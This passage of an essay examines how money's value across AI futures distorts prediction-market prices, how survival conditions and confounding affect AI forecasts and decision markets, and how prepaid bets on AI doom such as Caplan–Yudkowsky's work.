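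An extra dollar of capital therefore earns its usual return and also increases its owner's claim on future wages. Suppose the average household owns $100,000 of capital and expects AI wages worth $200,000 in total. With λ at 1, another $1,000 of capital brings 1% more AI labour, worth $2,000. Each extra dollar is worth three dollars to the household, which would justify the weight of 3 in Ana's table. If AI has also tripled the household's consumption, each of those dollars adds only a third as much to its well-being, and the weight falls back to 1.

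Households in the model start equally rich and have the same reason to save, so they all save more and nobody's share of AI labour increases. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off. The extra capital lowers the return that firms pay on it. But interest on bonds rises, because bonds don't count towards a household's share of AI labour. A household will lend only if the interest makes up for the share it could have gained by buying capital. This extra interest grows with λ, with the chance that AI arrives soon, and with the value of the future wages.

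Maresca ran the model with two sets of dates for transformative AI. One follows forecasts by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The other follows Metaculus forecasts, which put more probability on the next few years. The table shows yearly interest rates at the start.

| λ | One-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
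|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.05% | 7.21% | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| 1 | 9.85% | 12.22% | 16.34% | 12.47% |
| 2 | 10.50% | 12.88% | 17.70% | 14.11% |
| 4 | 10.87% | 13.29% | 18.51% | 15.44% |

Most of the increase comes from moving λ from 0 to 1. Making the competition fiercer after that adds much less.

The numbers are poor predictions of what households would actually do. At the start, those in the model save around 80% of everything the economy produces, a result that Maresca himself calls extreme. Without the competition, they would run down their capital for the first 5 to 12 years, because they expect to be richer later. He also assumes that every household believes the specialists' forecasts, and leaves out extinction. Another important assumption is that the supply of AI labour is fixed, so one household can gain only at another's expense. If people could build more AI workers, they would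 have less reason to compete over the existing ones. (In a 2026 paper, Maresca takes up falling interest rates instead.)

Event contracts have a further problem with timing. In the model, only capital held when AI arrives counts, but a YES contract on AGI pays only after AGI has arrived, too late to increase anyone's share. In reality the division of wealth might take years, so a winner might still have time to buy into the companies that own the robots. The weight of 3 is therefore more plausible for a contract that pays within days of AGI's arrival than for one that settles at a distant deadline.

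### Whether today's owners would keep their wealth

The argument for a high weight also assumes that people keep what they own. In *Dos Capital*, thezvi complains that economic debates about AI often rest on assumptions the participants haven't stated or even noticed. Stratechery questions this assumption, finding it odd that AI would become so capable yet remain under human control and the property law of 2025. A reader of Trammell and Patel expects AIs to end up with the capital, because fast change creates new kinds of assets and AIs would know more about them than human investors would. The human share would then fall to roughly zero, even though humanity survived.

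Dollars may be less safe than other property. A commenter on L Rudolf L's post argues that a nuclear power plant would stay valuable because AIs need electricity, but that AIs might have no reason to trade resources for government-issued currency. Event contracts pay in currency, so a winning contract could be worth nothing even if capital matters more than ever. If Ana thought dollars would become worthless in 5 of her 25 ordinary futures with AGI, her price at a weight of 1 would fall from 41 cents to 37.5 cents.

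### What money is worth to an altruist

Someone who wants to use her winnings to help others values money for different reasons. *$1 billion is not enough*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, urges the OpenAI Foundation to spend tens of billions of dollars a year. The post argues that if AI succeeds, the world will be so rich that the Foundation's gifts will do less good, so it has no reason to wait to spend its money until AI is already ending poverty and curing cancer.

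One commenter disagreed, replying that many recipients would rather have $10,000 in six years than $100 today, and that if OpenAI builds AGI, the Foundation's shares could become an endowment for all of humanity. A hundredfold gain over six years is a return of about 115% a year. But waiting is better only if a dollar loses less than 99% of its usefulness in that time and humanity survives. Donors who want to reduce the risk of extinction have the clearest reason to give soon, because their money can't help once the outcome is settled.

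Suppose such a donor shares Ana's probabilities. If the contract pays after the outcome is settled, she gives a dollar no weight after extinction, and none in abundance because nobody needs her help, so her price is 33 cents. If it pays as soon as AGI arrives, and any catastrophe would take years, she could spend her winnings on safety work in the 15 futures that would otherwise end in extinction. If she gives a dollar in those futures a weight of 3, the earlier payout raises her price to (45 + 25) / (45 + 25 + 50), or 58 cents.

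She can also spend her stake on safety work today instead of betting. If a dollar does twice as much good now as it would in an ordinary future, a late-paying YES contract is worth 12.5 cents to her and a NO contract 25. She would buy neither while YES costs between 12.5 and 75 cents. People who worry a lot about AI may therefore stay out of the market because they have better uses for their money, so their absence isn't evidence that they doubt their forecasts.

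### Disagreeing on the price but not on the probabilities

Suppose Ana expects abundance to satisfy all her wants, so she gives a dollar in that future a weight of zero. Clara agrees with her about the chances of AGI, extinction and abundance, but wants to buy a galaxy, so she gives that dollar a weight of 3. Ana's price is 33 cents and Clara's is 52. If Clara buys YES from Ana at 45 cents, Clara expects to gain about 8 cents and Ana about 9, each by her own standards. They trade even though they agree about AI, whereas on an ordinary question an observer would take the trade as a sign that they disagreed about the event.

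The weights make it harder to infer a trader's belief from a price. Suppose a trader would buy YES when its price is below 41 cents and NO when it is above, and she divides the AGI cases as Ana does.

| Weight of a dollar in abundance | Belief in AGI that gives a price of 41 cents |
|---|---|
| 0 | 58% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 39% |

With a weight of 3, Ana's belief is below the price, so the price is no longer a lower limit on the probability she gives to AGI. A market price can also change without any news about AI. If an essay on capital persuaded traders like her to raise the weight from 0 to 3, the price could rise from 33 cents to 52 while everyone still gave AGI a 50% chance.

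## Asking forecasters to assume survival

Prices depend on what money is worth as well as on what traders believe. Someone who only wants to know Ana's beliefs can ask her for an unpaid forecast instead, but has to make clear whether her answer should cover the futures in which humanity dies out. One way to do this is to ask for a conditional forecast, which is the probability of one event assuming that another event happens. Here the assumption, called a survival condition, is that no existential catastrophe happens before the question settles.

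### Writing the question

A conditional question needs an event, a condition, a date, and a rule for what happens if the condition fails. A question for Ana might read, "Will AGI arrive by the end of 2035, assuming that at least four billion people are alive then? If fewer are alive, no forecast counts." Whoever writes the question would also have to define AGI.

Counting the people alive is easier than judging whether an existential catastrophe has happened, but the count can lead to the wrong conclusion. Billions of people could be alive under the permanent rule of a hostile AI, which would be an existential catastrophe, and a pandemic could kill five billion without ending humanity's future. To classify such cases correctly, a question writer has to describe them in the question and name somebody to judge them.

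Small differences in wording can change the answer a lot. Out of 100 futures, Ana expects 50 without AGI, 35 in which AGI arrives and people survive, and 15 in which AGI kills everyone before the end of 2035.

| Question | Ana's answer |
|---|---|
| Will AGI arrive by the end of 2035? | 50/100 = 50% |
| The same, assuming no extinction before AGI arrives | 50/100 = 50% |
| The same, assuming no extinction by the end of 2035 | 35/85 = 41% |
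| Will most members of an expert panel agree, at the end of 2035, that AGI has arrived? | 35/100 = 35% |

The condition "by the end of 2035" removes the 15 futures that end in extinction, but "before AGI arrives" keeps them, because AGI arrives before the extinction in all of them. Under the panel question, these futures count as failures because no experts would be alive to agree.

If a question doesn't mention survival, some people will assume it and others won't. Two forecasters who share all of Ana's beliefs could then answer 41% and 50%, and a reader would think they disagreed about AI.

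### What a refund changes

Conditional markets usually return the stakes if the condition fails, as in the die game. Dynomight, a pseudonymous blogger, discusses such markets in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025). In ordinary cases, the price should be near the conditional probability.

After extinction, though, a refund is as worthless as a payout. Ana's price for an ordinary YES contract on AGI by 2035 was 41 cents when a dollar was worth the same to her in every future where people survived. Adding a survival condition leaves that price unchanged:

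| Contract | AGI, people survive (35) | No AGI (50) | Extinction (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary YES | Gains 59 cents | Loses 41 cents | A dollar nobody can spend |
| YES with a survival condition | Gains 59 cents | Loses 41 cents | A refund nobody can spend |

The ordinary market price was already conditional on survival. Stating the condition mainly helps readers, who might otherwise take 41% as Ana's overall forecast. It also affects people who trade to express an opinion, because those who share Ana's beliefs would move from 50% to 41%. A refund has some value to a profit-seeking trader if the condition can fail while people are still alive to spend the money, as in the pandemic that kills five billion.

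Refunds also make trading less profitable. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* (2025), from Manifold's newsletter, considers a trader who thinks a contract priced at 50 cents is worth 80. If the contract's condition has an even chance of failing, the possible refund halves her expected gain, from 60% to 30%. The newsletter's author wouldn't make such a bet when savings accounts pay 4%. But 30% over five years is about 5.4% a year, slightly more than savings would earn, though with far more risk. Refunds discourage trading less when the condition is more likely to hold, and a survival condition usually will.

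Linked claims avoid refunds. In slides called *Conditional Markets* (2002), the economist Robin Hanson splits a dollar into claims on combinations of events, such as "war and a troop move" or "no war and a troop move". The probability of a good result given decision A is then the price of "good result and A" divided by the price of A. *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (2025) proposes replacing refunds with this design.

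For Ana, the four combinations of AGI and survival have these values:

| Combination in 2035 | Unpaid forecast | Price she would pay |
|---|---|---|
| AGI and survival | 35% | 41 cents |
| No AGI and survival | 50% | 59 cents |
| AGI and extinction | 15% | 0 cents |
| No AGI and extinction | 0% | 0 cents |

Dividing the first row by the sum of the first two gives 41% in either column. Only the unpaid column also shows the risk of extinction. A survey that asks for all four probabilities therefore lets readers answer any of the questions above. Checking that the four numbers add up to 100% also catches some mistakes.

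### Garrabrant's objection

A survival condition can mislead even when forecasters handle it correctly. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the theory of AI alignment, explains why in *Don't Condition on no Catastrophes*. People often ask for the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, given that civilization doesn't collapse for some other reason first. He thinks most of them mean to ask a different question, which is what date the forecaster would give if other catastrophes couldn't happen.

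In his example, Alice would think AGI equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 100 years if she ignored every other danger. She would think the same of a nuclear war that kills everyone if she ignored AGI. The two dates are independent, and whichever event comes first prevents the other.

With nuclear war out of the picture, Alice's median date for AGI is 50 years from now. To find her median given that AGI comes first, let x be the fraction of the century that has passed. If AGI's date is x, it beats the war with probability 1 − x. Early dates for AGI are therefore more likely to survive the condition than late ones. The condition holds in half of all futures, so dividing by 1/2 gives a density of 2(1 − x), and the chance that AGI arrives by x is

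P(AGI by x | AGI first) = 1 − (1 − x)²

This reaches one half when 1 − x = √0.5 ≈ 0.707, so x is about 0.293 and the median is about 29 years. Garrabrant gives 33 years as the median, but that is the mean:

mean = ∫₀¹ x × 2(1 − x) dx = 1/3, or about 33 years

The condition has moved Alice's median 21 years earlier, although she has learned nothing about AI.

Her chance of AGI within 50 years shows the effect just as clearly. In 25 futures out of 100, neither event has happened by then, and the other 75 divide evenly between the two.

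| Question | Alice's answer |
|---|---|
| Will AGI arrive within 50 years? | 37.5/100 = 37.5% |
| The same, assuming no nuclear war within 50 years | 37.5/62.5 = 60% |
| The same, assuming AGI comes before nuclear war | 37.5/50 = 75% |
| The same, if nuclear war were impossible | 50% |

Setting the condition at the deadline shifts her answer less than requiring AGI to come first at any time does, but still raises it by 10 points.

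Garrabrant instead suggests drawing a random future from Alice's beliefs and keeping it if AGI comes first. If nuclear war comes first, say in year 40, you draw a replacement only from the futures in which neither event happened before year 40. If the replacement has a war in year 70, you draw again from the futures in which neither happened before year 70, and so on until you get a future in which AGI comes first.

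Garrabrant's procedure can replace the war in year 40 only with an AGI date after year 40, whereas ordinary conditioning would draw from all the futures in which AGI comes first, including those where it arrives in year 5. For Alice, AGI arrives within 50 years and before a nuclear war in 37.5 of the original 100 futures. Replacements add another 12.5, bringing the total to 50%, the answer she would give if nuclear war were impossible.

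A commenter on the post shows that assuming no catastrophe can make a forecast date earlier when the possible disaster gets worse. Suppose someone expects people to reach another planet in 50 years if all goes well, but sees an even chance of a disaster that would delay them. A 10-year delay makes the average forecast 55 years, and a 40-year delay makes it 70. But if the disaster is bad enough to count as a catastrophe, the forecaster has to assume it won't happen, and the forecast drops back to 50.

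Other commenters doubted that the new procedure works when the two events have common causes. Governments funded much early computing for war, and military rivalry might speed up AI while making nuclear war more likely. Suppose Alice thinks a hostile century and a calm one are equally likely. In the hostile century, there is a 50% chance of nuclear war in year 10, and AGI arrives in year 20 unless that war happens. In the calm century, there is no war and AGI arrives in year 60.

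Of 100 futures, 25 have AGI in year 20, 25 have nuclear war, and 50 have AGI in year 60. Given no war, the chance of AGI within 20 years is 25/75, or 33%. Garrabrant's procedure also gives 33%, because it replaces the war in year 10 with outcomes from the same 75 futures. If nuclear war were impossible, the 25 war futures would also have AGI within 20 years, and the chance would be 50%. In this case, assuming no war makes AGI look later because it removes futures in which rivalry would have produced AGI quickly.

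One commenter therefore preferred to ask directly what Alice would predict if she left out other dangers. Another suspected that most people already answer this way, whatever the wording, so rephrasing the question might not change survey results much. The direct question works well for a danger that is separate from AI, such as an asteroid. It is less useful for extinction by AI itself, because a forecaster who imagines that AI can't kill anyone leaves out the risk many readers want to know about.

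### Undoing the condition

The law of total probability turns a conditional forecast back into an overall one. If S means survival, then

P(E) = P(E | S) × P(S) + P(E | not S) × (1 − P(S))

Ana thinks people have an 85% chance of surviving, and that AGI has a 41% chance of arriving if they do. She also thinks only AGI could cause extinction by 2035, so AGI must have arrived in the 15% of futures where people go extinct. Her overall chance of AGI is 0.41 × 0.85 + 1 × 0.15, or about 50%.

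A reader who knew only the 41% and the 85% could still set limits on the overall chance of AGI. It would be 35% if AGI arrived in none of the futures that end in extinction, and 50% if it arrived in all of them. This range widens as survival becomes less likely.

Surveys often use conditions unrelated to survival, and readers forget those too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from a panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The panelists estimated the chance that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year in which this would happen if it does.

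Its definition of AGI requires a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100. Given agreement, the experts' median year was 2050.

The 50% applies only if the panel agrees before 2100, and reporting it as "experts give AGI a 50% chance by 2050" omits that condition. If the panel doesn't agree before 2100, it can't have agreed by 2050 either, so the second term of the formula is zero.

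| Year | Chance by then, given agreement before 2100 | Implied overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 0.8 × 25% = 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 0.8 × 50% = 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 0.8 × 75% = 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. A straight line between the last two rows puts that around 2057 or 2058, well after the headline date.

These overall figures are rough because each is the product of two medians, which may come from different people. Suppose three experts put the chance of agreement before 2100 at 50%, 80% and 95%. Assuming agreement does come before 2100, they put the chance of it coming by 2050 at 50%, 20% and 90%, respectively. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's two answers gives overall chances of 25%, 16% and about 86%, with a median of 25%. Measuring this error in the overall figures would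 require the individual answers. The Institute could avoid the problem by multiplying each expert's two answers before taking the median.

Survival is also an unstated condition of this question, since a panel can agree only if its members are alive. An expert who thinks AGI has a 95% chance of arriving before 2100, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone before the panel can vote, should answer 80%. An expert who thinks AGI has an 80% chance of arriving and is harmless should give the same answer. The first expert's answer understates the probability she gives AGI, and dividing it by her chance of survival would not recover the 95%, because AGI also arrives in the futures where everyone dies.

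### Why a forecast given survival is not advice

People who want a good outcome may ask what futures that go well have in common. Suppose a forecaster gives a pause in AI development a 20% chance, and thinks humanity has a 90% chance of surviving with a pause and a 60% chance without one. Out of 100 futures, humanity survives with a pause in 18 and without one in 48, so the chance of a pause given survival is 18/66, or about 27%.

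The forecaster thinks survival is 30 percentage points more likely with a pause. Even so, 73% of the futures that go well don't have one, because most futures have no pause. Somebody who learned only the 73% figure might wrongly conclude that a pause is unnecessary.

The 30-point difference doesn't prove that a pause would help, either. Careful governments might be more likely to order a pause and also better at managing AI in other ways. The following numbers reproduce the forecaster's probabilities, even though a pause has no effect at all:

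| Governments | Futures with a pause | Futures without a pause | Chance of survival, with or without a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| Careless | 4 | 64 | 50% |

People survive in 90% of the 20 futures with a pause (16 + 2) and in 60% of the 80 without one (16 + 32). If a careless government ordered a pause because of these percentages, people's chance of survival would still be 50%.

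A common cause can also make a pause look dangerous. The forecasting company FutureSearch asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 about a law pausing the training of the most advanced AI in the United States before the end of 2026. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* reports that the model gave a 62% chance of an AI disaster causing over $1 billion in damage if the law passed, and 8% if it didn't. The model's explanation was that such a law had only a 1.5% chance of passing and would probably be enacted only after a shock. The 62% reflects the emergency that would lead to the law, so it isn't evidence that the law would cause a disaster.

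FutureSearch sells a forecasting method meant to avoid this. It tells its AI forecaster to imagine advising a particular person who is about to make the decision. It recommends the method only when one person will make the decision soon, supplies the relevant background, and can't easily reverse the choice. A single donor's grant can meet those conditions, but a law passed by Congress doesn't, and the company acknowledges that it hasn't solved its own example.

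Inferring the effect from changes in ordinary prices runs into the same difficulty. Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond* (2026) uses this method for Graham Platner, a Democratic candidate whom traders thought might withdraw. Suppose news raises a candidate's chance of withdrawing by 20 points and his party's chance of winning by 2. If the news changed nothing else, the party's chance of winning must be 10 points higher if he withdraws than if he stays, because 20% of 10 points is 2. The estimate for Platner was also about 10 points. The article notes that the method assumes the news mostly affected his chance of withdrawing. A similar assumption would fail when estimating the effect of a pause from news of a dangerous AI, because that news would make both a pause and a catastrophe more likely.

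### Yudkowsky's question about good outcomes

Yudkowsky asked a question of this kind on Manifold: if AGI has an okay outcome, what will be the reason? He set a high standard for "okay". Existing people must not die or suffer another awful fate, and the future must achieve at least 20% of the value that the best possible one could have had. A copy of Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome* from early 2026 shows these prices, among others:

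| Reason for the okay outcome | Price |
|---|---|
| Training on human data and rewarding kindness simply works | 19% |
| AI develops slowly enough for people to solve problems as they appear | 18% |
| Something wonderful that no option describes | 16% |
| AI does the alignment research | 9% |
| Humanity delays AI and makes a huge effort to solve alignment | 6% |
| Worldwide coordination prevents powerful AGI while people find another path, such as raising human intelligence | 3% |

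The two options that depend on delay add up to 9%. No one can tell from that figure whether delay is worth attempting. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 possible futures turn out okay. Humanity makes a serious effort to delay AI in only 20 of the 1,000, and delay leads to an okay outcome in 18 of those 20. Delay then accounts for 18 of the 200 okay outcomes, or 9%, even though it raises the chance of an okay outcome from about 19% to 90%.

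In the comments on *Manifold*, Yudkowsky's post about the question, a reader nearly drew advice from the prices. The reader grouped the options by what someone should do if each were true. "Keep your day job" and watch television received 20%, taking chatbots very seriously 32%, and racing to find alternatives 13%. But the reader then recognized that every figure assumed things had gone well, and that if success was very unlikely, the effort should go into making it happen.

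Another user complained under the market that its prices would be poor forecasts because "you can't collect if you're dead". This objection is weaker here than for a question on extinction. Nearly every option pays only if existing people survive, so the risk of death does little to favour one option over another. The exception, priced at 1.9%, is the option in which civilization crashes before powerful AGI and a wiser one replaces it, which would count as okay even if many people now alive died. The prices could still be distorted because money might matter more after slow progress than after a superintelligence creates abundance.

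Other problems probably matter more. The options overlap, and the market may take decades to settle. One trader urged another to sell his position and use the mana on questions that would resolve sooner. The idea that early AGIs would work honestly with people on alignment stood at 11% in an earlier copy of the Manifold question and at 1.3% in the later copy. On Manifold's version with answers written by users, "Eliezer finally listens to Krantz" (Krantz is a Manifold user) reached 14%. These prices are a better guide to which ideas traders find interesting than to how likely each idea is.

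Yudkowsky also warned that listing many ways for things to go well can make a good outcome seem more likely than it is, because people tend to assign more probability to something when it's divided into many parts. He had listed 15 such ways, but hadn't done the same for the ways things could go badly.

### Whether conditional markets reveal causes

Hanson has long argued that conditional markets could guide decisions. Under futarchy, his proposed form of government, voters choose their goals and the government adopts whichever policies the markets predict will achieve them. In 2025, Dynomight objected that the prices in these markets estimate P(result | decision), the chance of a result after learning that someone made the decision. A decision-maker needs P(result | do(decision)), the chance of the result if she makes the decision herself. For example, a market might predict a lower Tesla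 share price if the board fires Elon Musk because a falling price could be the reason for firing him.

*Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015) had already described the problem. It shows how a conditional market could make an American president seem responsible for a nuclear attack when North Korean politics had affected both the election and the attack. Dynomight further claimed that letting the market make the decision doesn't solve the problem, and supported this with an example involving two coins.

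Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin, with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Traders buy contracts on each coin. The organiser flips the coin with the higher price, pays its holders a dollar for heads, and refunds everyone who bet on the other. Coin A is the better choice on current knowledge. But suppose traders expect to learn what B is before the market closes. If B always lands heads, its price rises, the organiser flips it, and its holders win. If it always lands tails, its price collapses and they get refunds. At a price p, B is fair when

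p = 0.59 + 0.41p

which gives a dollar. As in the die game, the refund has removed the losing cases.

When Manifold user Bolton Bailey ran the experiment, the price of B rose to around 90%, as predicted. Manifold's newsletter criticizes the set-up as artificial because traders knew the exact odds and that the answer was coming. It also describes a game of rock, paper, scissors in which a market chose the moves against one player and won 4–3. The newsletter doesn't treat that as a serious test of futarchy, and one close match is little evidence of whether the prices reflected causes.

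Hanson replied in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025) that the bias arises only when new information appears after traders set a price and before somebody decides. In Bailey's version, traders learned what B was a day before the close, so the final prices were a sound guide.

Dynomight had also proposed a version in which the bias could last until the end. Each day, there is an equal small chance that the market closes or that the organiser reveals coin B. Half the time the market closes first. If the organiser then flips B, its fair price is

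p = 0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × (0.59 + 0.41p)

or about 74 cents. That is higher than coin A's 60, so the market chooses the worse coin. Hanson accepts that prices are biased in this case. His remedy is to run a separate market just before each possible decision, with "wait" as a third option, so that no information can arrive between the price and the choice.

*Decision Selection Bias* says that people who know the decision-maker's reasons should be allowed to trade. It also says that a government could randomly reject 5% of the changes it would otherwise adopt. These rejections would show what happens without a policy when the government's other information is unchanged.

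*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* makes a stronger objection, which doesn't depend on information arriving late. Suppose market prices determine whether an enormous bronze bull is built in Times Square. The statue would waste money, but traders may believe it would be approved only if the economy were strong. A contract that pays according to national welfare if the statue is approved is then worth more, even to someone who knows that the statue does harm. The high price leads to approval, which confirms the belief.

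The same analysis shows that deciding a few cases at random would help little. Suppose the market would approve the bull in 90% of strong economies and 10% of weak ones. If a coin flip decides 5% of cases, the rates become 88% and 12%, so approval is still very informative about the economy.

Settling bets only when the decision was random would remove that link from the payouts, but it would create an opportunity for manipulation. Suppose officials choose randomly between two contractors 1% of the time, and otherwise choose the one with the higher market price 80% of the time. A contractor who pushes up its own price wins the contract through the market's influence about 79% of the time and loses its bets only 0.5% of the time. It could risk about 158 times the contract's value and still break even.

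Evidence from real organisations is limited. Ford once ran internal markets on whether customers would like certain car features, if the company tested them. Prices in the low and middle range turned out to be much too high. *Futarchy is parasitic* suggests that traders treated a decision to test a feature as evidence that it was good. But Ford may have cancelled some of those markets instead of settling them at zero, which could also explain the pattern.

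Even Hanson's remedies would be difficult to apply to a pause in AI development. A government would have to leave to chance whether to adopt a pause it considered necessary for survival. Legislators also take months to pass a law, so alarming news could easily arrive after the market price is taken but before the vote. And if traders were betting on whether humanity survives with or without a pause, those who correctly bet on extinction could never collect.

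## Bets in which the optimist pays first

The economists Tyler Cowen and Bryan Caplan think people worried about extinction can still bet on their beliefs, even though they couldn't collect a payout afterward. Cowen tells them to buy protection against a market crash. Caplan tells them to borrow heavily or make a prepaid bet, in which someone who expects survival pays them now and gets the money back with a gain if the world survives. He has made two such bets. They show that betting on the end of the world is possible, but their terms reveal surprisingly little about anyone's probability of extinction.

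### The challenge to people who expect catastrophe

Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026) gives Cowen's version, which is to buy puts, contracts that let their owner sell shares at a fixed price until a fixed date. Suppose a share index stands at 100 and Ana buys the right to sell it at 60 within a year. If the index falls to 40, her put is worth 20. If it never falls below 60, she loses what she paid. Cowen suggests spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on puts like this one, which pay only in a severe crash, and keeping the rest of one's savings in ordinary investments.

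The journalist Tom Chivers expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees some risk that it kills everyone. Betting against shares would therefore probably lose him money, and the bet would be pointless if AI did kill everyone. Cowen replies that many catastrophes would frighten investors well before everyone died, leaving time to cash in the puts.

The puts pay off only if the crash comes before they expire and while the exchanges still work. Ana could buy puts every year during a long boom, lose their whole cost each time, and then die in a disaster that gave investors no warning. *You can't really bet on doom*, an essay on LessWrong, describes someone who bets on a collapse by 2030, loses everything in a boom, and sees the collapse arrive in 2032. Cowen's advice therefore suits people who expect a slow, visible disaster better than people who expect a sudden one. The newsletter Slow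 Boring reports that people worried about AI have mostly given its author optimistic investment advice, such as buying shares in the chip maker Nvidia, because they expect AI to become very profitable before it becomes deadly.

Cowen suspects that worried people who won't buy puts sense deep down that AI won't be so bad. But people often fail to act on beliefs they sincerely hold. According to *You can't really bet on doom*, even people with a fatal diagnosis change their non-medical spending very little. The essay also argues that strange financial choices make people lose the trust of those they want to persuade. A pension is useful in any future where its owner lives to draw it, so saving for one is consistent with a high estimate of the risk.

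In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) says he has never met a person expecting AI doom who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years. How much such a person should borrow depends on how likely they think doom is. Ana gives extinction by 2035 a 15% chance. If she borrows a dollar for nine years at 4% above inflation, she will owe $1.42, but she expects to repay 0.85 × 1.42, or about $1.21. The risk of extinction lowers her effective interest rate from 4% to about 2.1% a year, which mildly encourages her to borrow. Somebody who gave extinction a 90% chance would expect to repay only 14 cents. Caplan's challenge is strongest against people like that, though even they would have a 10% chance of facing a decade of debt.

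### How a prepaid bet works

In a post for Econlib (2012), the economist Garett Jones called the design an "uninsurance policy". The pessimist collects money first, as an insurer does, but pays out only if there has been no disaster. A reader noted that Yudkowsky had already proposed something similar.

The two sides first agree on a date and on what counts as survival. The optimist then hands over the stake, which the pessimist can spend at once. If the catastrophe happens, nobody is left to claim the debt. If it hasn't happened by that date, the pessimist repays more than the stake, usually adjusted for inflation. *Betting on bad futures* describes the repayment as the original money plus interest and a penalty for being wrong.

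Having the optimist pay first solves the problem that makes extinction contracts hard to trade, because each side receives money when it can still spend it. The optimist pays the pessimist now, and the pessimist pays him back later if the catastrophe hasn't happened.

### Three bets

Caplan and Yudkowsky made the best-known prepaid bet in January 2017. Greg Colbourn, an investor who supports the campaign group PauseAI, has since taken the pessimist's side in such bets with Caplan and with Vasco Grilo, a donor who gives mainly to animal welfare.

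| Bet | Optimist paid | Pessimist owes, before adding inflation | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky | $100 in 2017 | $200 | 1 January 2030 |
| Grilo and Colbourn | €10,000 in 2024 | €20,000 | January 2028 |
| Caplan and Colbourn | $250 in 2026 | $500 | 1 January 2030 |

In October 2026, none of the three has reached its date.

The 2017 bet concerns only a world ended by unaligned AI. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface when 2030 begins, even if a hostile AI rules them forever. If everything looks normal, Yudkowsky can't avoid paying by arguing that the world is a simulation or that an AI is deceiving everyone. If Yudkowsky dies, his main heir takes over the debt, provided the heir inherited more than $200.

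In the comments on Caplan's announcement, Yudkowsky said that the bet didn't necessarily represent a strong view about the date. He explained that he had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars in 2016, while Caplan kept winning, and joked that he was exploiting Caplan's luck by getting him to bet on humanity's survival.

In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo (2024) describes a bet with Colbourn, who thought AGI was zero to five years away and about 90% likely to cause doom. Grilo put the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year. Grilo sent the €10,000 directly to PauseAI, and Colbourn or his heirs must pay €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, if any of them are alive at the end of 2027. If American consumer prices rise 12% between April 2024 and December 2027, the payment will be €22,400.

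### When the optimist comes out ahead

Let S be the stake, R the repayment in today's prices, t the number of years, and r the yearly return above inflation that the optimist could earn elsewhere. The bet beats investing the stake if

chance of repayment × R > S × (1 + r)^t

Grilo uses a return of 5%, roughly what shares worldwide have earned above inflation since 1900. Over the 13 years of the 2017 bet, $100 would grow to about $189. The repayment is $200, so Caplan needs at least a 94% chance (189/200) of getting it. Grilo's €10,000 would grow to about €11,960 in 3.67 years, so he needs only a 60% chance of receiving the €20,000. For Caplan's bet with Colbourn, which lasts just under four years, the required chance of repayment is at most 61%.

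These percentages look like minimum probabilities of survival, but for someone who would otherwise have kept the money invested, they aren't. Extinction would make his investments as useless as the debt. Let s be the chance that people survive and c the chance that the pessimist pays if they do. The comparison becomes

s × c × R > s × S × (1 + r)^t

and s cancels. An optimist who privately gave extinction a 50% chance could still accept the 2017 terms if he was at least 94% sure that Yudkowsky would pay in a world with survivors. Caplan applied the same reasoning when he said that he would have accepted these odds for an end of the world from any cause, since he couldn't collect after any of them.

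As with event contracts, survival does matter to an optimist who would otherwise spend the stake this year. Grilo's estimate of the risk is so low that this hardly affects him. He expects to realise 90% of the bet's potential benefits, which he values at $8,720 in additional donations. That is the gain over giving away the €10,000 immediately. Compared with investing the money and donating it in 2028, the gain is about $6,600.

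### Why the pessimist should compare the bet with a loan

Under Caplan's 2017 announcement, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan. A bank can't collect after extinction either, so a pessimist who borrows from one also gets money now and repays only if people survive. If i is the interest rate above inflation on the best loan available, the bet is cheaper when

R < S × (1 + i)^t

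The chance of extinction doesn't appear in this condition, because it reduces the expected cost of the loan and the bet in the same proportion.

Repaying double after 13 years costs about 5.5% a year above inflation, since 1.055 to the 13th power is about 2. Caplan described the bet as mainly a prediction that real interest rates (interest rates minus expected inflation) would stay below that level. Repaying double after 3.67 years costs Colbourn about 21% a year, and his debt to Caplan costs him at least 19%.

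Yudkowsky's 5.5% excludes inflation, which advertised loan rates include. With inflation at 2.5% a year, his rate is equivalent to an ordinary loan at about 8.1%. If he borrowed $100 for 13 years at 6%, he would have to repay $213. Under the bet he would have to repay about $276, because the $200 rises with inflation.

A commenter on Grilo's post thought Colbourn's terms were even worse, because Colbourn could instead borrow €10,000, give it to PauseAI and repay about €15,000 four years later, at roughly 11% interest a year. Other readers pointed out that the bet gave Colbourn publicity as well as money.

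### What the terms reveal about beliefs

A casual reader might take the doubling in these bets as odds of two to one and conclude that the pessimist gives doom at least a 50% chance. That would be right only under several assumptions. Suppose the pessimist spends the stake at once, has no other way to borrow, gains nothing from publicity and will certainly pay if people survive. He benefits if

chance of survival × R < S × (1 + d)^t

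where d is his yearly discount rate, the extra return he would need to postpone spending if there were no danger. The table shows the chance of survival below which each bet benefits him.

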